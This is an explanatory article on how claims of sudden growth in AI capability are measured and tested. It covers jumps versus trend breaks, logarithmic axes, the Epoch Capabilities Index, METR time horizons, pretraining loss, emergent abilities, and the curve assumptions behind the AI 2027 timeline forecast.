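# Sudden growth in AI capability and scientific output, and how claims of it are tested

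## What a claim of sudden growth says

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence by scores on tests, the length of the jobs that AI systems can finish, and how well the underlying programs predict text. They forecast by drawing trend lines through the results, but they disagree about the shape of those lines. Some expect capability to keep rising at about the recent pace or to speed up gradually. Others expect bursts in which capability rises as much in a few months as it used to in years. Now that AI systems prove theorems and find flaws in software, the disagreement has spread to scientific output. An August 2026 study in *Notes*, the research updates of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examines whether discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms have accelerated.

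By late 2026 both sides could cite data. In November OpenAI published a record of its models' error in predicting a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But two broad indices of what finished models can do showed no break in trend at that date, as METR researchers acknowledged in a note covered by Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR did find that progress on an index kept by Anthropic had sped up about 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that the tasks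 OpenAI's systems complete reliably in the company's own daily work had lengthened far more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations implied.

Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions and operate software. Developers build one in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, the error in OpenAI's record, does not depend on reinforcement learning. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and either stage can improve a model's score. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against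 a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Analysts also choose which models to count. Many use a frontier series, which keeps only the results that beat every earlier one. In data from Epoch AI, a research institute, GPT-4 set a record of 126 in March 2023. Claude 2 came out four months later with a score just under 120, so a frontier series leaves it out.

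One record can show a sharp break in a year when another shows none, so "AI progress has suddenly sped up" means little until someone names the record. Even then, the claim could mean quite different things.

### One measure, four histories

An invented measure of some ability starts at 10 and gains 2 points a year. If that rate never changes, the measure reaches 20 after five years and 30 after ten, which is steady progress.

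Now suppose that in year 5 the measure goes from 20 to 40 all at once, then gains 2 points a year as before. This jump is worth ten years of progress, because 20 points take ten years at the earlier rate. From then on, the measure stays ten years ahead of its old schedule.

Suppose instead that in year 5 the yearly gain rises from 2 points to 4 and stays there. This is a trend break with no jump. A year later the measure is at 24 instead of the 22 it would have reached at the old rate, and few people would notice. The gap grows by 2 points every year for as long as the new rate lasts.

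In smooth acceleration, the yearly gain keeps growing, for example from 2 points in the first year to 2.2 in the second and 2.4 in the third. The gain reaches 4 points in year 11, but that year is not a sudden change, because the gain rises by the same 0.2 points every year.

| Year | Steady progress | Jump in year 5 | Trend break in year 5 | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
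| 5 | 20 | 20, then 40 | 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 39 |
| 15 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| 20 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 88 |
| 25 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |

In year 15 the measure is about 60 in the jump, the trend break and the smooth acceleration. Someone with only the first reading and that one could tell only that progress had beaten the old line. Even with a reading every year, the trend break and the smooth acceleration are hard to tell apart, because they stay within 2 points of each other over those fifteen years. After year 15 the histories diverge permanently, so it matters to know which one is under way.

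Real records can show both a jump and a steeper trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, with other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. It is similarly unclear whether Anthropic's index shows a jump, a steeper trend or both. METR argued that a jump alone could not account for the data. The forum writer dprkay, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), fitted the data well with a jump at the arrival of one large model, Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

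That model had already set off a debate when it appeared. On Anthropic's index, it seemed to represent about six months of progress in only two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed four possible reasons, which match the four histories fairly well. The score might be a fluke, in which case progress was still steady. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for training, an increase it could not repeat, which would make the result a jump. Models might be learning general skills of planning and error correction that carry over to ever longer tasks, in which case the curve should keep bending upward. Or AI might have raised the pace at which Anthropic's researchers work, which would be a trend break and possibly the start of something larger. Todd thought the fluke and the computing power were the most likely explanations, though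 a single point above the trend line is compatible with all four.

### "Discontinuous" progress and the time scale

Hardly anyone who writes about discontinuous progress in technology uses "discontinuous" in its mathematical sense, in which a function's value jumps from one level to another without passing through the levels between. A frontier series consists of separate records, each a little above the last, so every new record would be a discontinuity in that sense.

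In this field, the working definition of a discontinuity is a jump that is large when converted into years of progress at the earlier rate. The "ten years" above comes from this definition. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) applied it to 37 technological trends, counting departures of ten years or more and calling only those of more than a hundred years "large". The invented jump would only just meet the ten-year threshold.

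The conversion depends heavily on what counts as the earlier rate. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier rises by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 for reasoning models. A new model that scored 7 points above the record would represent fourteen months of progress at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. The assumed shape of the trend can matter far more. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. Grace noticed that warship sizes had followed a curve that steepened faster than either of these, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

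Whether growth looks sudden also depends on the time scale. Grace's data on tall structures show the record rising from 5 metres to 13 over seven thousand years, then to 146.5 metres in about a century as five Egyptian pyramids broke it in turn. That century looks like a single jump on a chart of the whole period, but a chart of the century alone shows separate steps with years of work between them. Grace thinks the basic event was a change in the growth rate, and that the first of the five pyramids was only the start of it.

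The same difficulty arises with AI over much shorter periods. A steady six-month rise looks like a jump to someone who measures once a year or compares it with decades of computing data, but someone who measures monthly sees a slope with a beginning and an end. Neither is mistaken, but they will misunderstand each other unless they say how long the rise took and how long a record they are comparing it with.

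### What a logarithmic axis changes

Many charts of AI progress have a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts, as they would on an ordinary axis. A rise from 10 to 20 therefore looks as tall as a rise from 20 to 40 or from 50 to 100.

A logarithmic axis changes how all four histories look. Steady progress looks like a slowdown, because the yearly gain of 2 points is a rise of 20 percent at first, 10 percent by year 5 and only 5 percent by year 15. The jump from 20 to 40 is a doubling, so it appears as tall as the whole climb of the first five years. Had it come in year 45, taking the measure from 100 to 120, it would still have been worth ten years of progress but would appear only about a quarter as tall. The trend break appears as a kink, where growth rises from 10 percent a year to 20, and then the line flattens as 4 points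 become a smaller share of the total. The axis is most misleading for smooth acceleration, which appears to be slowing because the yearly gain, though it keeps growing, shrinks relative to the level, from 20 percent in the first year to about 10 percent in the eleventh.

A quantity that grows by 10 percent every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a curve that keeps getting steeper on an ordinary one. Two analysts can therefore describe the same numbers differently, one as constant growth and the other as acceleration.

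METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Analysts usually plot its logarithm, as Epoch AI did, because progress then follows a roughly straight line. Steady progress on such a chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and a trend break means the doublings speed up or slow down.

Equal distances on that axis may not be equally hard to cover. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and estimated that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten and take up the same height on the chart. A run of models improving at an even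 pace would climb very fast through the easy stretch and then appear to slow down, so the scale alone can produce a bend in the line.

### What each claim means for warning time

Suppose that something important happens when the invented measure reaches 100, such as a model becoming able to do something dangerous or take over some job. In year 5, a forecaster extends the old line and expects this in year 45. If progress stays steady, the forecast is right and people have forty years to prepare. The date moves up to year 35 with the jump, year 25 with the trend break, and year 22 with the smooth acceleration.

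The four histories differ in how much of the warning people can use, as well as in their dates. A jump upsets forecasts all at once. If the level that mattered had been 35, the old trend line would have put it seven and a half years away on the day the jump reached it. Levels beyond the jump remain easy to forecast, because the line moves up but keeps its slope.

Soon after a trend break, the old line still gives nearly the right value for the present, but its forecasts are badly wrong. The break is hard to detect early because scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, a model of June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90 percent interval from about 159 to 166, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Uncertainty of that size can obscure a small change of slope for a while, and waiting to be sure leaves less warning time. If analysts of the invented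 measure need three years to become confident of the break, seventeen years remain until the measure reaches 100, while anyone still relying on the old line expects thirty-seven.

When growth accelerates smoothly, no single date marks the change. Straight-line forecasts also predict milestones too late, even when they use fairly recent data. A forecaster in year 10 who extends the latest yearly gain of 3.8 points will expect the measure to reach 100 in year 26, four years after it does. But the acceleration is visible in the data from early on, and a forecaster who fits a curve to it has a fair chance of getting the date right if the same pattern continues.

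Forecasters have already made errors of this sort with AI. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The choice of line matters a great deal. Todd estimated that if existing trends continued, they would probably lead to something like artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) in three to four years. An acceleration could bring it in one or two.

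A jump in one measure can sometimes be predicted from the trend in another. Before 1957, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane. The first intercontinental missile cut the trip from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, a jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress. An unpowered missile must already be travelling extremely fast to cover that distance. Grace points out that rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, so anyone watching them could have foreseen that the transatlantic record would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

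Some of the data that might warn of sudden growth in AI belong to the companies. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss as a tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a laboratory can learn something about a model before anyone outside has used it. Cotra and Denain's fit dates the break in OpenAI's loss to February 2026. OpenAI published the figures in November, so people outside the company learned of the break about nine months after it began. METR's evaluators saw internal data at Anthropic, but their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

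## How AI progress is turned into a trend line

Calculating each point on a chart of AI progress requires choosing tasks, a scoring rule and a scale. Those choices can bend a trend line as easily as a change in the technology can. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and pretraining loss are based on very different choices.

### Stitching benchmarks into one index

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because all models below a certain ability score 0 percent and all models above a certain ability score 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models improve so fast that their scores soon go from near 0 to near 100. The paper therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one long scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

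The mathematics comes from item-response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each AI model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark should score 73 percent, and a model one unit below it 27 percent. With a slope of 2, those scores become 88 and 12 percent. A steep benchmark therefore sharply separates models near its own level but gives little information about the rest. Test designers call this property discrimination. In the ECI, it depends on how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's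 tasks varies, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

The formula originally gave the chance that a given person would answer a given question correctly. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied it to AI by treating each AI system as a person and each problem or game as a question. The ECI is coarser because it treats a whole benchmark as one question.

For example, suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and that model A scores 73 percent on the easy one and 27 percent on the hard one. A is then one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units above the easy one. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73 percent. That puts B two units above A and three above the easy benchmark, so the formula predicts that B would score 95 percent on the easy benchmark without anyone having to run the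 test.

Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks at once, searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the known scores. The current index adds Bayesian modelling, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* says builds uncertainty into the results. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that a score means nothing by itself. Differences between scores are meant to be comparable, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality follows from the choice of the logistic curve and is hard to check independently.

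### Turning human working time into a horizon

METR wanted a scale with a unit that people already understand, and chose the time a person needs to do a task. METR researcher David Rein described some of the tasks in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking the file likely to contain a password from a list of file names takes seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. In one of the longest tasks, an engineer repairs a neural network that has been partly scrambled, which takes roughly eight hours.

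METR times people with relevant skills as they attempt each task, typically with about four attempts per task. It discards the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, to limit the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian note in their re-analysis of METR's results that METR had no valid timings for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

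The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that one task can seem harder than another without taking longer. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, for people who know how, though the second seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out as far as possible and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, because models can already solve olympiad problems but still fail at long, ordinary jobs.

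Next, each AI system attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 note for METR (2026), gives the curve that METR fits to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, regardless of how long the AI takes, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each AI. This is the item-response formula again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. An AI with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1 should pass 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. With a β of 0.5 the curve is flatter, and an AI with the same horizon should reach 80 percent only on tasks of fifteen minutes or less.

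A single curve is fitted to tasks of all lengths, so results at one end can change the estimate at the other. Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, though it had actually failed some. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and without them it was steeper and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length. In another METR note, Thomas Kwa warns that the 80 percent horizon is therefore not an independent check on the 50 percent one, and explains that an AI's 80 percent horizon can even fall when it gets better at very hard tasks (METR, 2026).

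In the last step, analysts plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Release dates play no part before this step, so the exponential growth is a finding about the models, not an assumption METR built into the method. However, Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the same results and found that they matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

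### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss involves no tasks at all. Developers set aside some text that the model has never trained on, known as held-out text, and have the model predict it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came:

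loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Statisticians call this quantity cross-entropy. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1, the four terms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.11 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.12. The token given a probability of 0.1 contributes about half of the loss. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 3, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

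Loss is useful for spotting a break in a trend. Every token contributes, so a modest amount of text gives a precise figure, and small improvements show up that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, the text is split into tokens in the same way, and it was kept out of training.

Loss also has a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect model. Nobody knows exactly how high the floor is, so analysts have to estimate it, and the same curve can look like ordinary progress or a remarkable advance depending on their estimate. A fall in loss from 1.0 to 0.9 removes a fifth of the removable error if the floor is 0.5, but half of it if the floor is 0.8.

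### How a scale can make or hide a break

Suppose four successive models get 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent of steps right, and a job takes 20 steps in a row with no chance to correct a mistake. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing the job is the accuracy per step raised to the twentieth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 20 correct steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
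| 0.80 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 69 |

The same four models show different trends depending on the measure. If they came out a year apart, the first column would show progress slowing down, with gains of 10, 5 and 4 percentage points, while the second would show it speeding up, with gains of 11, 24 and 46 points. The third column, which works like a time horizon, doubles twice and then grows fivefold, so on a logarithmic axis it rises steadily and then more steeply at the last model. The error rate follows the same pattern in reverse, halving twice and then falling by a factor of five.

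Researchers argued over this effect in the early 2020s under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper plotted scores against the computing power used in training. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computing power, then rose sharply at the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

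Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced most of these leaps. The arithmetic test gave credit only when every token of the answer was right, so a smooth rise in accuracy per token became a sharp rise in the score, as in the table. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead, the same models improved smoothly. Larger test sets also showed that the small models had been doing slightly better than chance. A small test can miss this, because a model with a 1 percent chance of getting each question right will more often than not get all the questions wrong on a test of 50. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit.

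Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied that the strict rule is often the one that matters, since someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 deserves no partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted test results against pretraining loss. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This pattern held even under smooth scoring rules. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered, which changes less predictably with scale.

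The 2023 criticism is a valid warning that a sudden jump in a pass-or-fail score does not show a sudden change inside the models. But it does not show that thresholds are never real, or that thresholds created by the scoring are harmless. If a cyberattack takes 20 correct steps, the threat to defenders grows as in the second column of the table, and anyone tracking the first column could have predicted that growth.

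### Whether capability has a vertical axis

Nobody has shown that the units of AI capability on any chart of this kind are equal in size, as kilometres are equal in length. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the scale, and one can stretch or squeeze parts of the scale without changing the order of the models. If only the order is reliable, it is hard to see what "capability is accelerating" could mean.

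The choice of scale can change how large an increase in time horizon looks. The 50 percent horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that one update added more than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes, to Opus 4.5. Most people would find the logarithmic description more sensible, but that is a judgement about what capability is and can't be settled with data.

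The ECI has this problem too, because its spacing comes from the logistic curve, and a different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The ECI also depends on a changing set of tests, since designers keep writing new benchmarks to challenge current models. If the newer tests distinguish more sharply between models, or favour what the newest models happen to be good at, progress can seem to speed up when it has not. The item-response model can separate the effect of better models from that of sharper tests only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape.

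These problems don't affect questions about order, such as whether a new model beats the old record. They also don't affect questions about concrete outcomes. The share of week-long programming jobs that an AI finishes is meaningful whether or not it measures capability in general. The item-response scale also has a real but narrower meaning. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one more unit of ability multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7 at any level. This makes it a proper unit of success at benchmark questions, but how that success relates to whatever else people care about is still an open question.

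Sharp breaks also survive a change of scale better than gradual bends do. When the invented measure's yearly gain jumps from 2 points to 4, the line's slope doubles at the break on both an ordinary axis and a logarithmic one, because a smooth change of scale stretches the line by the same factor just before the break and just after it. Changing the axis can turn a straight line into a curve, so claims of smooth acceleration depend heavily on the choice of axis, but it cannot remove a corner. This test may fail if the readings are too sparse to tell a corner from a curve, or if the scale itself has a corner at that level.

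METR's scale bends fairly sharply among easy tasks, those that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian, who identified that range, propose two checks for any measure that expresses ability in outside units such as human time. The units should predict which tasks an AI will fail, and equal distances on the scale should mean equal gains everywhere. METR's tasks pass the first check well overall and fail the second in that range. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the results nearly matched METR's published horizons on the same logarithmic scale. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability at METR's tasks than of the working time in its label.

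The trend depends on how the horizon is defined as well as on the choice of axis. The usual horizon is the length of task that an AI completes 50 percent of the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the longest task at which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the success rate an AI has to beat falls as tasks get longer. By this definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by the usual definition over the same period.

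### How firm the time-horizon trend is

The human task times used to calculate the horizons are imprecise, but METR's calculation treats each one as exact. Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

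Both results follow from the logarithmic scale. If METR's engineers all took 2.3 times as long as they should have, every task length, and so every horizon, would be 2.3 times too long. On a logarithmic axis the whole line would move up by the same distance and keep its slope. So the trend can be sound even if nobody knows whether a given model's horizon is five hours or twelve. This kind of error doesn't interfere with detecting a break, because a break is a change of slope. But it does affect any forecast that attaches a date to a particular horizon, such as a month of work. With a doubling time of four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves that date by nearly five months.

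An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have found stronger engineers for the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. Stronger engineers finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are. For example, if the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in sixteen months, it doubles every four months. If the tasks at the long end should count as twice as long, the horizon actually rose to 32 hours and doubled every 3.2 months. If the bias began only above a certain task length, it could also create a false break in the trend or hide a real one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle the question.

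### What a usable series needs

When analysts change the tasks used to measure AI progress, they have to test the old models again. Comparing old models on the old tasks with new models on the new ones could create a false break in the trend line, upward or downward. In January 2026, METR raised its number of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors (METR, 2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), went further by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff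 considered useful.

The series also needs enough results before and after the suspected break. Two or three points cannot establish the earlier slope, which is needed for comparison with the later one. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real break.

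Estimates become imprecise well before any model reaches a test's ceiling. By March 2026 the best models passed most of METR's tasks, and Barry counted none longer than 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra reported on Planned Obsolescence that the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide is consistent with a steep trend, a flat one or a sudden leap.

Stated uncertainty should include the choice of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of error in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15 percent of the tasks are public. When Barry left those out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning problems at which the model excelled. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. If a claimed break in the trend depends on the latest point, someone should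 check whether that point depends on as few as five tasks.

A frontier series has its own bias, because a model can set the record partly through lucky testing errors. If every new model in a year has a true score of 150 and testing errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best measured score will average about 151 with two releases and about 153 with ten. More releases can therefore raise the record without any progress. Fitting the trend to all strong models, including those that narrowly miss the record, reduces the problem.

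How often a laboratory releases models also changes the shape of the line. If its models improve by 1 point a month, the line climbs in small steps when it publishes each one, but stays flat and then jumps by 12 points when it publishes only in December. If the laboratory switched from yearly to monthly releases, its published results, which had lagged behind its actual work by six months on average, would nearly catch up, and its progress would seem to surge.

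Release dates can mislead even when releases are regular, because a company may hold a finished model back for safety tests or rush its release to compete with a rival. If one model is released six months after its training ends and its successor only one month after, models finished a year apart appear seven months apart on the chart, and progress seems about 70 percent faster than it was. The date training ended would be a better guide to the pace of the work, but outsiders often know only the release date.

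## Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves

To extend a trend line, a forecaster has to assume a curve, and most arguments about AI progress use one of three. Each comes from a rule about how fast a quantity y grows at a given value of y. In the formulas, t is time and dy/dt is the amount that y gains per unit of time.

In exponential growth, the gain is proportional to the level:

dy/dt = ry, which gives y = y₀e^(rt).

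Here y₀ is the starting level and r is the constant growth rate. Every doubling takes ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. At 10 percent a year, a doubling takes about seven years, whether y grows from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with the level:

dy/dt = ky^(1+b), with b above 0, which gives y = (bk(T − t))^(−1/b).

The growth rate is now ky^b, so y grows by a larger percentage as it gets larger. T is the date when the bracket reaches zero and y becomes infinite, and it is finite for any b above zero. If y starts from y₀ at time zero, T equals 1/(bky₀^b). Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, which is half as long if b is 1 and about 90 percent as long if b is 0.15.

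In logistic growth, the growth rate falls as y approaches a ceiling K:

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K), which gives y = K / (1 + Ae^(−rt)), where A = (K − y₀)/y₀.

While y is far below K, the bracketed term in the growth law is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. The yearly gain is largest when y reaches half of K, and then shrinks towards zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shape for benchmark scores.

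In the table, all three curves start at 1 and take about four months to double for the first time. On the hyperbolic curve, each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Month | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 32 | 96 | 31 |
| 30 | 181 | 9,100 | 153 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million | 339 |
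| 39 | 861 | 35 billion | 463 |
| 40 | 1,024 | infinite | 506 |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in month 40 because its doubling times, 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months, have a finite sum. Each doubling time is 0.9 times the one before, so the sum is the first term divided by 1 − 0.9, or 4/0.1 = 40. The first ten doublings take about 26 months, the next ten take about 9, and the infinitely many that remain take about 5 in total.

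No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic law must stop holding some time before T. It may describe growth well until then, but nothing in the curve shows when it will fail.

### The shortening doublings in AI 2027

A well-known AI forecast used this kind of curve. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which accompanied it, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which was 15 minutes in March 2025.

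They were unsure about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to each doubling taking the same time, 45 percent to each taking 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent to each taking 10 percent more. Jurkovic gave the same three possibilities 50, 40 and 10 percent. Their median estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, not 4. If each later doubling takes 10 percent less time, the doublings add up to 45 months and the horizon becomes infinite around December 2028.

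The choice of curve greatly affected the date. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of working time, about 16 doublings above 15 minutes. Those doublings take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but 37 months if each is 10 percent shorter than the last. Both figures leave out the speedup the forecast expected from AI helping with AI research, which makes even its "exponential" version grow faster than exponentially.

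Lifland and Jurkovic had two main reasons for expecting shorter doublings. First, METR had found a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months since 2024, though the second figure came from only a few models. Second, they thought that two-month tasks are not much harder for people than one-month tasks, while the step from one day to two is larger. Someone who can plan a month of work and recover from mistakes may need few new skills to do two months of work. Lifland and Jurkovic did not know whether the same would be true of AI.

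The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has also argued that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite date. That conclusion depends on how the horizon is defined. Under METR's definition, an AI could outperform every human at every length and still have a finite horizon, because it might fail more often as tasks get longer. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in a note, and added that even a sound version of the argument might have little bearing on the range of horizons they were forecasting.

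*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, made the most detailed criticism. In the forecast, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is the first doubling time divided by the percentage by which each doubling time shrinks. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date. A horizon that started at a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes would still pass a trillion years within the 45 months. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

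This objection applies more to how the forecasters set up the curve than to hyperbolic growth. In the growth law above, a lower starting level means a slower start and a later T. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon but keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months has assumed a different law, with a larger k. Lifland replied similarly that someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also think shortening doublings less likely at that stage. But the objection does show that the forecast depends almost entirely on two numbers, and that one of them, the 10 percent reduction, was close to a guess. Neither of the main reasons for expecting shorter doublings implies exactly 10 percent. With a reduction of 5 percent the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and with 15 percent after 30. The original simulation nevertheless used exactly 10 percent in every run that had shortening doublings.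 A chart published with the scenario had a caption that implied 15 percent, and Lifland confirmed to titotal that the forecasting model had not produced that chart.

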